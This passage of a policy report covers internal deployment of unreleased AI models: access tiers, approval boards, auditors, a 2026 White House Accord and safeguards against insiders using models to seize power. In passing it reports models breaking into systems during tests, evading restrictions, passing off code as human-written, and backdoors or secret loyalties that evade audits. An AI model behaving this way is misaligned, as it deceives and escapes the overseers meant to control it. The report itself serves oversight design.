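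Given these numbers, a one-day check is too short, and two or three weeks with the researchers would be reasonable. The stage would end when the company had enough evidence, rather than after a fixed waiting period.

### What reopens a gate

Approval applies to a particular version of a model with particular permissions, and it should lapse when either changes. Further training is the clearest reason to retest, since it can remove old faults or introduce new ones. The company could repeat the quick checks after every update and the full set only after major training, because running every test after each small update would be impractical.

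New tools and permissions matter as much as further training. Anthropic thinks Mythos Preview was no less aligned than earlier models but posed more risk because it was more capable and staff used it for new kinds of work. *Claude Mythos Preview System Card* quotes Anthropic's explanation that staff often gave the model more permissions and supervised it less. A company that retests only after further training would miss the risk from such changes in use.

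Charnock and colleagues' list of privileged tasks could serve as a checklist for new uses. For example, a model approved for engineering work would need new approval before it generated training data, because it could then influence its successors.

Developers should also repeat testing and approval before giving a new group of users access. According to The Next Web, roughly 50,000 contractors had conversations with Anthropic's models that bypassed the company's bioweapon filters. A check before they got access could have caught the lapse.

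Near misses are harder to define. Stix and colleagues propose that the oversight board re-examine permissions after a near miss or new information about what a model can do. They would also treat anything that invalidates the safety case or weakens one of its claims as an incident. This is a good test because nobody has to wait for serious damage. The break-ins during Anthropic's cybersecurity tests would qualify even if they had harmed no one, because they weakened the claim that the company would notice misbehaviour.

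After the break-ins, Anthropic paused outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and, for several weeks, its riskier reinforcement learning. It restarted most of this work after building new monitors, but kept some training tasks on hold until someone could review them by hand. Earlier, in April, it had frozen changes to its training tasks for about a month, found problems in more than 10% of the tasks, and brought those back only after fixing them. These pauses affected training and testing, but a company could handle staff access in the same way.

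### Whether gates delay the discovery of problems

Early use is one of the main ways that companies find problems, so requiring testing and approval before staff get access could delay the discovery of the failures this is meant to prevent. Apollo Research sees a danger that companies may learn what internal models can do through "dogfooding", or using their own product, instead of through scientific tests. But Anthropic and OpenAI both learned things from internal use that their tests had missed, and Mowshowitz, who criticizes much of Anthropic's argument, thinks early internal use is valuable if the company monitors it properly.

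Staged access keeps most of this benefit, because the testers and researchers start using the model while the rest of the staff wait. It also limits the damage from any faults they discover. Mythos Preview stopped every similar evaluation job across the company, which it could do because it had access to all of them. If it had had access only to the jobs of 20 testers, they would have found the same fault with much less damage. Choosing testers from different teams would help make up for the small size of the group.

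Some failures are so rare that they will appear only after thousands of people have used the model, so monitoring has to continue after final approval. Someone, or at least a reliable automated system, also has to review the results. Before the summer of 2026, Anthropic generally checked only a sample of its evaluation transcripts, and only after the tests had finished, which helps explain how its models could break into real companies' systems without anyone noticing.

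## Rules on who may use an unreleased model and for what

Stix and colleagues propose an internal usage policy that specifies which employees may use a model and what they may do with it. The oversight board would write this policy after agreeing to deploy the model internally. Only people who need the model for their work would get access, and the policy would attach conditions to that access.

They take the idea partly from industries that handle dangerous products before selling them. When a US company test-markets a new chemical, for example, the restrictions can include a limit on how many people may receive it. Acharya and Delaney similarly want AI companies to learn from the strict security practices of nuclear and biological research.

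### Access tiers

Stix and colleagues suggest at least two access tiers, which are classes of users with the same permissions. Selected staff with security clearance, such as security research teams, would have full access, while other teams, such as product and sales, would have limited access or none. The tiers would narrow as models become more capable. The company would test each new model, and the board would use the results to decide which employees may use it.

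This example covers the easy cases. Salespeople can do without an unreleased model and are probably among the employees least able to do serious harm with one. The researchers who keep full access understand the training systems and could do much more damage.

For researchers, limiting the type of access is more useful than simply granting or denying it. Delaney and colleagues distinguish between sending requests to a model, fine-tuning it (training it further) and having access to its weights. A researcher who wants help with an experiment usually needs only to send requests. Someone who can fine-tune the model could train it to stop refusing requests, and someone with access to the weights could leave with a copy. Stix and colleagues want to make it impossible for any employee to do large amounts of fine-tuning unmonitored.

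Delaney and colleagues also want companies to count how many people can use helpful-only versions, and to include the weights of retired models that are still highly capable. Retired models are easy to overlook because people focus on the newest one.

The European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), a voluntary code for developers of general-purpose AI, has a similar rule. Companies that sign it agree to authorise access to an unreleased model's weights only for the people and software that need it, and to recheck these authorisations at least every six months. A company could deploy a model internally and announce it between two checks. Anthropic, for example, announced Mythos Preview six weeks after giving it to staff.

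Narrow tiers also put a powerful model in fewer hands, which makes things worse if the company's leaders are the ones misusing it.

### Terms and training for staff

Customers have to accept terms of service that prohibit dangerous uses, and Stix and colleagues think staff should commit to comparable terms. Charnock and colleagues give examples of uses that a developer might prohibit: letting a model put code into production on its own, access customer data unsupervised, modify its own weights, or access clusters of AI chips. The ban on access to clusters would rule out a lot of AI research if a company applied it literally. A workable version would limit how much computing power a model may use without permission.

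Written terms help a well-meaning engineer decide whether to leave an agent running overnight with permission to edit code. They also make it easier to discipline someone who ignores the rules, though they won't stop an employee who has decided to steal a model.

Stix and colleagues would require training before anyone gets access and have staff practise responding to incidents. Training could use real incidents to warn people against giving a more capable model more permissions and less supervision, which Anthropic's staff often did with Mythos Preview.

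### AI systems as users

AI systems now use internal models alongside employees. According to *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026), a company may let an internal AI system read its private code, change experimental code, launch training runs and work with other internal AI systems. Stix and colleagues therefore want usage policies to cover AI systems as well as people. Each system would count as a "principal", a user with its own identity and permissions.

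Suppose a researcher asks an agent to find out why an experiment failed. The agent starts four more agents, and one of them sends a request to a helpful-only model. If they all use the researcher's login, everything they do is logged under the researcher's name, and every agent can do whatever the researcher can do. If each agent has its own identity, the security team can see which one contacted the helpful-only model and cut it off without locking out the researcher.

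Separate identities also help with code review. A rule that people must check model-written code works only if the company knows which code a model wrote. Claude Mythos 5 once tried to pass off its code as a person's, which is harder if an agent can submit code only under its own name.

If one model can call another, an agent that isn't allowed to launch training runs could launch them through a second agent that is. The company could close this loophole by letting the second agent do only what both agents have permission to do. But staff would then be tempted to give the first agent every permission that any later agent might need. For the most sensitive actions, it's probably better to require a person's approval.

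Delaney and colleagues propose that companies report whether models can increase their own access without human involvement. If they can, the other limits have little effect.

### Enforcing the rules

Stix and colleagues list several technical controls, most of them standard in computer security. Expiring credentials remove access people no longer need and make a stolen login less useful. Usage limits cap how much anyone can do before someone notices. Logs let investigators reconstruct what happened, and separate networks keep a model away from systems it doesn't need to access.

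One proposal is to require more than one person's approval for the most sensitive operations, as the US military does with nuclear weapons. The company should assign the second approver rather than let the employee making the request choose one. Suppose 1 in 100 employees would knowingly approve a harmful request. If the system picks the approver at random, a malicious employee has a 1% chance of getting approval. If the employee can choose among 200 colleagues, about two of them would approve, and the employee may well know who they are.

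Stix and colleagues also suggest limiting the percentage of critical code that a model may write on its own, and strictly reviewing that code before it is used. A percentage is a crude measure because a single line of code can switch off a monitor. A limit also conflicts with current practice, since AI now writes most of the companies' code. A better rule would list the critical systems, such as training code, monitors and access controls, and require a person to review every change to them.

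The number of reviewers this takes depends on how long the list is. If a company's agents make 4,000 code changes a day and each review takes 15 minutes, reviewing everything would take 1,000 hours a day, or 125 people working full time. If only 5% of the changes affect critical systems, six or seven people could review them.

### Nadella's emergency brake

In October 2026, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, made a broader argument for this kind of control in *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era*. He thinks companies should treat advanced models as they treat powerful insiders. Even a model that isn't malicious can make mistakes or fall under someone else's control, as can any capable actor with access to important systems. Nobody can yet trace a model's behaviour to particular training data or weights, so he thinks companies should treat every model as compromised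 from the start rather than rely on the provider's assurances.

Nadella proposes putting the controls outside the model, based on a security principle from the 1970s that a program must not be able to interfere with whatever enforces its permissions. For example, a company could instruct a model not to open a database, but that works only if the model obeys. It's safer if the database rejects the model's credentials. Nadella also wants every meaningful action to leave a tamper-proof record that people can read, and an authorised person to be able to pause or shut down a model at any time, even mid-task.

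A company that stops an agent mid-task also needs to be able to find and stop any other agents or training jobs it started, since these may keep running. Interrupting a change to a database could leave the data inconsistent, so the company needs a way to undo unfinished work. Someone also has to notice the problem in time. OpenAI's targets allow up to an hour between first detecting worrying activity and pausing the work.

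Nadella is writing for companies in general, many of which buy their models from someone else. The advice is harder for a frontier developer to follow, because its models may help write the software that is supposed to contain them. Delaney and colleagues warn that access controls become much harder to rely on once models surpass people at software engineering and cybersecurity, since the models may find weaknesses in the controls.

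Nadella approves of using models to test one another but warns that a company can end up with one opaque model monitoring another. OpenAI and Anthropic both rely partly on AI monitors, and they have little choice because people can't read everything that thousands of agents do. This reliance makes simple controls, such as rejecting credentials, more valuable.

### A register of internal models

To apply any of these rules, a company has to know which models it is running. A register would list each internal model with its purpose, users, permissions, the person responsible for it and the date of its last assessment. A hypothetical company's register might begin like this:

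| Model | Purpose | Users | Permissions | Responsible person | Last assessed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research model | Coding and experiments | 200 researchers, 40 agents | Edit research code, start small training runs | Head of research engineering | 3 March |
| Helpful-only version | Measuring dangerous abilities | 12 safety testers | Answer requests on an isolated network | Head of safety testing | 3 March |
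| Monitoring model | Checking what agents do | 1 automated system | Read logs, pause agents | Head of security | 10 January |

As of 2026, few proposals seem to call for a register of this kind, though several include parts of one. Charnock and colleagues say developers would need to build an inventory of their internal models before they could report on them, and expect this to be one of the main set-up costs. They considered asking developers to disclose how many internal deployments are active and how long each has lasted, but gave this lower priority than disclosing what the models do, how autonomously they act and how the developer monitors them.

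In *Treat your AI models as insider risk*, the commentator Neely (2026) reports a talk in Sydney in which Nadella argued that every agent and model needs its own identity, permissions and audit trail. Neely compares this to a company's register of which employees may authorise what, and observes that most companies have nothing similar for AI agents. But the essay is only a few paragraphs long and doesn't specify what a register entry for an AI agent should contain.

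Other proposals cover individual columns of the table. Google's security guidance for AI recommends an inventory of all the models, data and code used in AI applications. The EU code requires a registry of every device and location where a company stores an unreleased model's weights, which would help prevent theft but wouldn't show what anyone uses the model for. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), an advocacy group's plan for US federal legislation, would make each developer name one officer responsible for its whole safety framework, including where it applies to internal use. A register would instead name someone for each model.

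McKernon, Glasser and colleagues propose in *AI Model Registries* that national governments keep databases of frontier models. Developers would have to register a model before deploying it publicly, so a model used only inside the company might never be registered.

An internal register would be useful mainly because auditors could compare it with the company's own records. If the logs for the example company showed 15 people using the helpful-only version, at least three of them shouldn't have had access. If the research model had received more training on 20 March, the company would need to assess it again. Auditors could also list every model running on the company's computers and look for any missing from the register.

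*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) explains that auditors start from an inventory of everything they might examine. They also need technical information such as system logs. Without it, they can judge whether a control is well designed but can't check whether it works.

A register can also be wrong. For about a year, Anthropic's bioweapon filters didn't run on its contractors' conversations, and a register filled in from memory by a manager would probably have listed the filters as working. A company should therefore fill in users, permissions and safeguards automatically from the systems that control them. It should also limit who can read the register, because a thief could use it to learn which models are worth stealing and who has access to them.

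### Whether researchers will work around the rules

The biggest practical difficulty is that research staff, and the models that work for them, need broad access. Researchers often can't predict what they will need, and a competitor may publish the same result while they wait two days for permission.

People who find a policy too slow may share logins, ask a colleague with more access to run something, or keep an old copy of a model under another name. This could leave the company worse off than a looser policy would, because it could no longer tell from its logs who did what. Agents make the problem harder, because a researcher could break the rules just by giving an agent a job that the rules block. Mythos Preview, for example, sometimes tried to get around restrictions to finish a task.

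Stix and colleagues reply that most research can continue as before, because the rules apply only to models above a dangerous capability threshold. But models above that threshold are increasingly the ones researchers most want to use.

Delaney and colleagues offer a more practical answer, although they are writing about risk reports. Under their proposal, a company wouldn't have to reassess a system after every minor change, such as a new tool, a bug fix or an edit to the system prompt. It would still have to report every three months, because many small changes can add up to a much riskier system. A usage policy could similarly allow routine changes immediately and require regular reviews of their combined effect.

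Access can also be partial or temporary. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* recommends tiered access, time limits and monitored sessions for auditors, who also need sensitive information. It gives the example of Apollo Research, which got temporary, rate-limited access to the private reasoning of two OpenAI models to test them for scheming. A company could similarly give a researcher fine-tuning access that expires at the end of a two-week project.

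These replies are reasonable, but there is little public evidence on how much usage policies slow research or how often staff evade them. Companies could collect some by tracking how long access requests take and how often they grant exceptions. If a team needs the same exception every week, the company should probably change the rule, because the team may otherwise stop asking and break it.

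## Boards and auditors with authority over internal use

Requiring approval before staff can use a model does little if the people who want to use it also grant the approval, so Stix and colleagues would divide the work between two bodies. An Internal Deployment Team of employees with technical or governance expertise would test the model, apply the restrictions and write a report. An Internal Deployment Overseeing Board would read the report and decide whether anyone in the company may use the model.

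The company could assign existing employees to the team temporarily or hire dedicated staff. Dedicated staff would probably be better, because an engineer who tests a model for a month and then returns to the group that built it has reasons not to annoy that group.

### One decision from test to approval

The appendix to Stix and colleagues' report describes how the two bodies would handle a hypothetical case in which a company wants to give a new coding and research model to 200 researchers.

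The team first tests the model with help from outside specialists. In this example, the model is good enough at hacking to cross a threshold in the company's safety framework. The team then applies the safeguards the company has promised for that threshold, such as cutting the model off from the internet and logging everything it does.

The team's governance experts then write a system card and an internal report on the tests and safeguards. The board reads both and hears from other teams in the company. It can ask for more tests or information. In this example, the board might notice that the team tested the model only on tasks lasting an hour, although the researchers plan to leave it running overnight. It could then have the team test longer tasks.

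Once the board has the new results, it might approve the model for coding and experiments but not for producing training data, and limit access to 150 researchers who need it. The board puts these limits in the usage policy and informs the team, which only then switches on access. The board can also share information about the model with the staff who will use it and with government agencies. Once access is on, the team keeps testing the model, enforces the policy and reports to the board.

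Neither the board nor the team can give staff access to the model on its own, because the board has no technical control over it and the team has no authority to open access. But anyone else who can open access, such as an executive with administrator rights on the research computers, could bypass both, so the company would have to make the team's approval a technical requirement.

Anthropic's 24-hour check of Mythos Preview followed a similar pattern, except that research leaders reviewed the testers' recommendation. An outside board might have insisted on a further stage before general internal use.

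A company that retrains its models every few days can't call a board meeting for each version. The board could instead approve a model for a particular set of uses and let the team clear small updates, provided the team reports them all.

### What the board can see, order and disclose

An oversight framework, separate from the safety framework, would set out the board's powers. Stix and colleagues want the team to update the board regularly on what each model can do and on any new uses staff have found for it. These updates matter most for models that stay in use for a long time while the company keeps changing them.

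The board would also have dashboards that track how heavily staff use a model and software that flags unusual access, much as banks monitor their trading desks. Other software would check logs against the usage policy and automatically lock out anyone who broke it.

It could carry out or order reviews, including daily checks of internal use, audits of who has access, and further assessments by outsiders. Employees could report concerns anonymously through a platform run by an independent third party, which would pass the reports to the board and, where necessary, the government.

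Outside experts who have other jobs cannot realistically do daily checks. A company's thousands of agents would produce far too much activity for a few part-time members to read, so the board would need its own analysts. Analysts borrowed from the company would depend for their careers on the managers whose decisions they were checking.

The framework should also state that the board can withdraw its approval. The worst behaviour of Mythos Preview appeared only after general access began. By then, a board that could only approve or refuse new models would have had no further decision to make.

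Stix and colleagues would let the board share information such as test results, usage policies and safety cases with selected government agencies. They would have it tell the public less, perhaps only that the board exists, who sits on it and how it works, because they worry that more detail would encourage companies to race each other. However, a board that can't publish its disagreements has little leverage if the company ignores it. One compromise would be to let the board announce that the company has overruled it, without describing the model.

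### Experts or officials

Stix and colleagues suggest two ways to fill the board. The company could appoint independent outside experts, either as a new board or as a group within an existing outside board. Outsiders have fewer conflicts of interest than employees and may be more willing to open an inquiry. Alternatively, the Frontier Model Forum could serve as the board provisionally. This seems a weaker option because the Forum represents the developers, and its members would be judging a competitor's model while knowing that the competitor might later judge theirs.

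In the other version, the board consists of officials from selected government agencies. Stix and colleagues think this may become appropriate once models are capable enough to raise national security concerns. Officials could require staff to pass background checks or obtain security clearances before using a model.

A company can set up an expert board within weeks, without waiting for a government to act, and can choose people who understand the tests. But the company is then choosing who judges it, and may be able to dismiss them. It can't dismiss government officials, but they answer to political leaders who may want the model for their own purposes or sooner than is safe.

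Stix and colleagues also describe an intermediate arrangement, in which experts sit on the board and a government agency receives the board's information. The agency could veto some decisions in high-stakes cases. This leaves routine approvals to people who have time for them, and lets the experts turn to the agency if the company stops cooperating.

### Internal auditors

The board gets most of its information from the team, so someone else has to check the team's work. Listed companies and banks normally have internal auditors, who test whether the company's controls work and report to the board so that the managers they examine can't suppress the results. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* considers how AI developers could do the same under a Chief Audit Executive, who would lead the audits.

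Auditors could examine the model itself, for example by checking whether tests for dangerous abilities reflect how it really behaves. This gives the most direct evidence of danger, but it requires scarce specialists and the results soon go out of date. Such an examination may not be feasible for an unreleased model that changes rapidly.

Auditing the systems around a model, such as access controls, monitoring and the protection of weights, costs less than auditing the model itself. The findings also stay valid for longer, because companies rebuild these systems less often than they retrain models. Auditing a company's decision-making is cheaper still, since it mostly involves reading documents and interviewing people, but it can give false reassurance. The credit-reporting company Equifax had risk registers and written policies for handling incidents, but in 2017 attackers broke in through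 a known software flaw that it hadn't fixed.

Auditors could start by comparing the date on which the board approved each model for internal use with the date on which staff first used it. If staff used a model before the board approved it, that would be a failure, and the auditors could identify it without judging whether the model was dangerous.

The company also has to choose who does the auditing. Its own employees know its systems and can examine its secrets without disclosing them, but outsiders may not trust their conclusions. Auditors hired from the safety team might also have to review controls they designed. An outside firm looks more independent and can start sooner, but it needs access to the secrets and may hope to sell the company other services.

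The proposal favours a permanent Chief Audit Executive who brings in outside specialists when needed. A developer without auditors could still begin with an outside firm, as the British bank Monzo did before moving most of the work in-house between 2018 and 2024.

Companies in other industries typically audit high-risk areas once a year. AI developers release a major model roughly every 110 days, by one estimate in the paper, so about three releases would pass between annual audits. Quarterly audits would be more current but would take up a lot of time for the people being audited, including safety staff. The paper therefore recommends quarterly audits mainly after serious incidents or for the areas of highest risk.

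Auditors can also do a rapid review, which takes six to eight weeks and gives more limited assurance. Even this would have been too slow for Mythos Preview. Auditors who started on the day staff got general access would have finished on the day Anthropic announced the model at the earliest, and up to two weeks later. Audits are therefore better for checking the approval process than for approving a particular model. Continuous auditing, in which software constantly checks the controls, could catch problems sooner, but it is expensive to set up and someone has to oversee the software.

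Access to secrets involves a similar compromise. Policies and organisation charts are fairly safe to share but reveal little about what happens in practice. Incident records and interviews reveal more. Logs, code and test results provide the best evidence but would do the most damage if they leaked.

A company could show the most sensitive material only to the Chief Audit Executive and have outside specialists rely on confirmed answers to their questions. METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk worked somewhat like this, according to *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*. METR relied mainly on Anthropic's responses to a detailed list of assumptions and did not inspect most of the underlying evidence. This approach protects secrets well, but it can't catch a mistake the company doesn't know about. For about a year, Anthropic could have answered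 wrongly, but in good faith, that its bioweapon filters covered its contractors. Evaluators working on site with an employee's access would have a better chance of finding such a lapse.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The name uses "Super Intelligence" to mean AI in general because Trump prefers that term (Hiscott and Hendrycks, *AISN #83*, 2026). In December, the White House listed xAI as SpaceX.

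The Accord commits each company to "four layers of controls and audits", according to the text quoted in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026). The company must monitor what its models can do and whether they are aligned, during training and deployment. An internal team must check that these controls work, and an independent outside auditor or evaluator must also assess them. Finally, an independent committee of the board of directors must receive reports from all of these people and make sure the company fixes any problems.

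This arrangement resembles Stix and colleagues' design but leaves out its central feature, the requirement that someone approve a model before staff can use it. The committee can insist that the company fix a problem, but by then staff may have been using the model for weeks. Its members are also company directors with a duty to look after the business, whereas Stix and colleagues' outside experts would have no such duty.

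It is also unclear how fully the Accord covers internal use. It covers training, so companies must monitor models well before release. But if a company takes "deployment" to mean public release, the Accord might not cover a finished model that only staff use. Its examples of risks are cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into systems unintentionally. They don't include automated AI research, which is one of the main reasons to worry about internal use.

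The Accord had no dates until 3 December, when the companies agreed to some at a meeting with the administration's AI task force, chaired by Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton. Semafor first reported the news that day and described the Accord as nonbinding, in a passage quoted by Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). The White House published the commitments that evening. The table lists them as Stan reports them in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026), with a question that each leaves open.

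| Deadline | Commitment | Open question |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | Can the team stop staff from using a model? |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | What may the auditor see, and when must it finish? |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls | How long may the timeline be? |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls | Who decides whether the standards are high enough? |
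| 31 January 2027 | Try to convene independent directors to check that the company is keeping its promises | What happens if the committee finds a failure? |

The order of the deadlines limits what the first review can achieve. Companies must hire auditors a month before they need to have minimum standards for the auditors to check. The board committee could meet on the day the standards take effect, before an auditor has had time to test anything.

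The pledges are voluntary, and companies face no penalty for missing a date, as Faisal notes in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (2026). Trump called the Accord morally binding and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves, according to Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026). The signatories accept that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, described the Accord as a start, according to The Hitavada's *Tech giants vow to safeguard ‘super intelligence’* (2026).

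Still, dates make the promises easier to check. From 1 January, journalists can ask each company who its auditor is, and a refusal to answer would be informative.

### OpenAI's board in November 2023

A board with full legal authority can still be forced to reverse a decision. In 2023, a nonprofit controlled OpenAI, and its directors could dismiss the chief executive. On 17 November they dismissed Sam Altman, saying publicly only that he had not been consistently candid with them. More than 700 of about 770 employees then threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, which had offered them jobs. Within five days, OpenAI had agreed to bring Altman back, and three of the four directors who had voted to dismiss him were leaving the board.

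Stix and colleagues cite this episode as evidence that an outside board can fail. They point out that much depends on the board's ultimate authority and on whether others can overrule or disband it.

Rules on appointment and removal, the obvious remedy, would not have been enough in OpenAI's case. Its directors already chose their own successors, and investors had no vote on who sat on the board. The directors who left did so under pressure, as part of a deal. Such rules would do more to stop a company from quietly replacing difficult members one at a time as their terms end. Stix and colleagues' expert board would be especially vulnerable to this because the company appoints it. Long fixed terms would help, as would a rule that the company can remove a member only for misconduct and must publish its reasons.

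Better information might have made more difference in 2023. Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, later said that the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter. Directors who depend on the chief executive for information will struggle to show that the chief executive has misled them. OpenAI's directors also gave little explanation to employees, who then had little reason to take their side. A board with its own access to logs, auditors and anonymous reports could show staff why it had refused to approve a model.

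The board also needs a budget that the company can't cut after an unwelcome decision. The budget would have to cover analysts and outside tests, and lawyers if the company disputed the board's authority. Stix and colleagues propose a board that could call in outside experts but don't specify who would pay them.

The overseeing board could use its main power more easily than OpenAI's directors could use theirs. Dismissing a chief executive puts the whole company at risk, so a board will rarely try it. Few researchers would resign over a three-week wait for a new model, but more might if the board kept refusing models while a competitor pulled ahead, especially if the delay threatened the value of their shares.

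No rule about appointments, information or money can prevent employees from leaving. Employees would find it harder to force out government officials by threatening to resign, because the threat wouldn't put the officials' own jobs at risk. This is a good reason to put at least a few officials on the board, or to give an agency the right to hear directly from the board when the company wants to overrule it.

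## Safeguards against insiders who would use unreleased models to gain power

OpenAI's employees helped bring back a dismissed chief executive in 2023 by threatening to leave. Employees could make the same threat against a chief executive who misused an unreleased model, but it would work only while the company needed them. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), a report from the research organisation Forethought, argues that advanced AI could remove this check on company and government leaders, so the people who control an unreleased model may be as dangerous as the model itself.

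### How a few people could seize power

Until now, nobody has been able to seize a state alone. A coup needs soldiers to follow orders, officials to keep governing and workers to keep the economy running, and any of them may refuse. In August 1991, the leaders of a coup in Moscow wanted special forces to storm the Russian parliament. The troops didn't attack, and the coup collapsed within days.

AI systems could eventually do the work of these soldiers and officials. If the systems obey whoever controls them, a leader would no longer have to persuade people to do that work.

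Davidson and colleagues describe two ways to get this obedience. A head of state could openly replace officers and officials with AI systems that answer only to the head of state. The leaders of an AI company would be more likely to use a hidden loyalty, which many researchers call a secret loyalty. Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* defines a model as having one if someone has deliberately caused it to advance a particular person's or group's interests without disclosing this. For example, military robots could pass an army's security tests and later turn on the government that bought them.

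The argument also depends on exclusive access. If only a handful of people can use a model that surpasses experts at strategy, hacking, persuasion and weapons design, nobody else can match what they do with it. A company creates this kind of access whenever it uses its best model internally without releasing it. An executive could use that model to build a hidden loyalty into its successor, which the company might sell to thousands of customers, including government agencies.

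### How much of this is possible now

AI has gone further in replacing staff at AI companies than anywhere else. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude now writes more than 90% of the code Anthropic adds to its codebase. Claude also led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. About 30,000 agents were working there at any one time.

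People see little of what these agents do. Anthropic's AI monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, or one or two in every thousand, and people read about 50 of those, which is at most one in a million of all transcripts. Pistillo and colleagues worry mainly about misaligned agents, but an executive who assigned a few hundred agents to a private project would also benefit from so little human review. People still make the most important decisions, such as whether to deploy a model, but those people are chief executives, chief scientists and members of safety committees, so leaders hold most of the remaining human control.

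AI agents that can write all of a company's code are still a long way from being able to replace an army. The company would have no power to arrest anyone, and people still staff the police and the armed forces. This step of the argument depends on future robots and autonomous weapons, and on governments buying them in large numbers.

In *AI Integrity*, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) distinguish sophisticated hidden loyalties from simple backdoors, which already work. A backdoor is a harmful behaviour that someone has trained into a model and that a trigger, such as a particular phrase, sets off. A model with a sophisticated loyalty would have to recognise opportunities to help its master and decide for itself how to use them, while hiding what it was doing. Banerjee and Aarne judged that current models lacked the intelligence, agency and situational awareness to do this, but might gain them in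 the near future.

*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, by Kwon and colleagues, mentions a deployed frontier model that regularly consulted one person's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. A crude loyalty might look like this from outside, but the example doesn't show that anyone intended the behaviour, and without intent it wouldn't meet the definition of a secret loyalty.

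Exclusive access already exists, but there is no public evidence that any unreleased model would let a small group overpower a state.

### Why insider-threat programmes don't cover leaders

Ordinary insider-threat programmes protect a company from its staff. Delaney and colleagues want companies to give regulators typical evidence about these programmes, including background checks before hiring, breaches of security rules, the number of employees flagged for worrying behaviour, and the number of people with each kind of access. They don't discuss leaders separately.

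Banerjee and Aarne point out that senior leaders can often override security controls, present unusual access as a business need and influence internal reviews. If an engineer copies a helpful-only model, the security team gets an alert, asks for an explanation and suspends the engineer's account. The team may get the same alert when the chief executive copies the model, but it would then have to investigate the person it works for.

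*Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (2026) quotes a US definition of insider risk as the threat that someone will use authorised access to harm the country's security. That definition could cover a chief executive, but the wording of the rules doesn't solve the problem of leaders who misuse models, because a company's leaders decide which access is authorised and eventually receive the reports of suspicious behaviour.

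Banerjee and Aarne cite the frauds at Theranos, Volkswagen and Enron as evidence that concentrated power without accountability is risky. None of these companies tried to take over a state, so the cases are weak evidence of how likely that is. Volkswagen is still a useful comparison because its cars contained software that recognised emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them. Outside researchers exposed this by measuring emissions on the road. A model with a hidden loyalty could also behave well whenever it recognised a test.

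An executive who can't personally edit training data needs an engineer's help, and the engineer may refuse or report the request. Once an AI agent can do the job, the executive no longer needs the engineer. Several proposed safeguards are therefore designed to make the agent refuse or to ensure that someone else finds out about the request.

### Rules that internal models also follow

Davidson and colleagues want developers to train models not to help anyone seize power illegitimately, including when the models are used internally. A model that refused to help would be doing what the troops did in Moscow. This rule mainly stops a leader who simply asks the model for help.

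Some developers already have such rules for their public models. The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution, which describes how its Claude models should behave, forbids them to help any group, including Anthropic, seize extreme and illegitimate control over society. But it covers only general-access models, and Anthropic acknowledges that some specialised models don't fully fit the rules.

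Insiders could get around a model's refusal to help with a coup by using a helpful-only version, which is trained not to refuse requests. To narrow this gap, a company could keep that one refusal in most helpful-only versions. A researcher measuring whether a model can help create a virus doesn't need it to help with a coup. Only the few people testing for coup assistance would need a version without the refusal, and they could use it on an isolated network.

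Training a model to refuse to help insiders gain power doesn't stop someone who can retrain it, so this safeguard depends on controls over who can change the model and on checks that nobody has changed it.

### Audits for hidden loyalties

Auditors can look for hidden loyalties by questioning the model, examining its internals, or checking how the company trained it. Questioning alone is unreliable. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) tested small models with a hidden loyalty to one politician. Black-box tests mostly missed the loyalty, even when the auditors knew the politician's name, while checks of the training data did better.

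Knowing the name did help somewhat, which matters inside a company because few people could both plant a loyalty in a frontier model and benefit from it. Auditors could therefore test for loyalty to each senior executive by name. They would also have to test for loyalty to the company itself and to any government it works closely with.

Checks of the data can also miss tampering. Banerjee and Aarne describe an experiment in which an AI checker failed to filter out harmful training data even though it had exact details of how the tampering worked. Auditors should therefore also check where each data set came from and who approved it, so that anyone who adds tampered data has to falsify a record or leave evidence.

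A leader could also let auditors test a clean model and then secretly swap it for another. Banerjee and Aarne recommend computing a checksum, a short code that changes if anyone alters the weights, and having the company sign each approved copy. Auditors could then confirm that staff are using the model they tested. This check provides very little assurance if the chief executive alone holds the signing key.

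### Coup evaluations

Stix and colleagues propose adding "coup evaluations" to the tests developers already run for dangerous capabilities. A useful evaluation would have to measure both whether a model is willing to help with a coup and how much difference its help would make. Researchers have made some progress on measuring the first but very little on the second.

The closest existing test is *PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, 2026). It contains 576 requests in English for help with gaining power, reducing someone else's power, or taking power from someone else. Martorell and colleagues sent them to 24 models, half from US developers and half from Chinese developers. On average, the models refused 23.6% of requests to take power from others. They refused 13.8% of these requests when the target was an individual and 41.3% when it was a whole society.

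The models gave at least some help with most requests, even when a society would lose power. This is less bad than it sounds, because the requests don't specify any means, some are set in fiction, and many ordinary ambitions involve taking power from someone, such as winning a licence that a competitor holds. Martorell and colleagues also switched off the models' reasoning, which may have changed how often the models refused.

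Models refused somewhat more often when the user was already powerful, but the effect was detectable only when all three kinds of request were combined. They also refused more often when the user claimed to be an AI agent, so an executive who worked through agents might be refused more often unless the agents concealed what they were.

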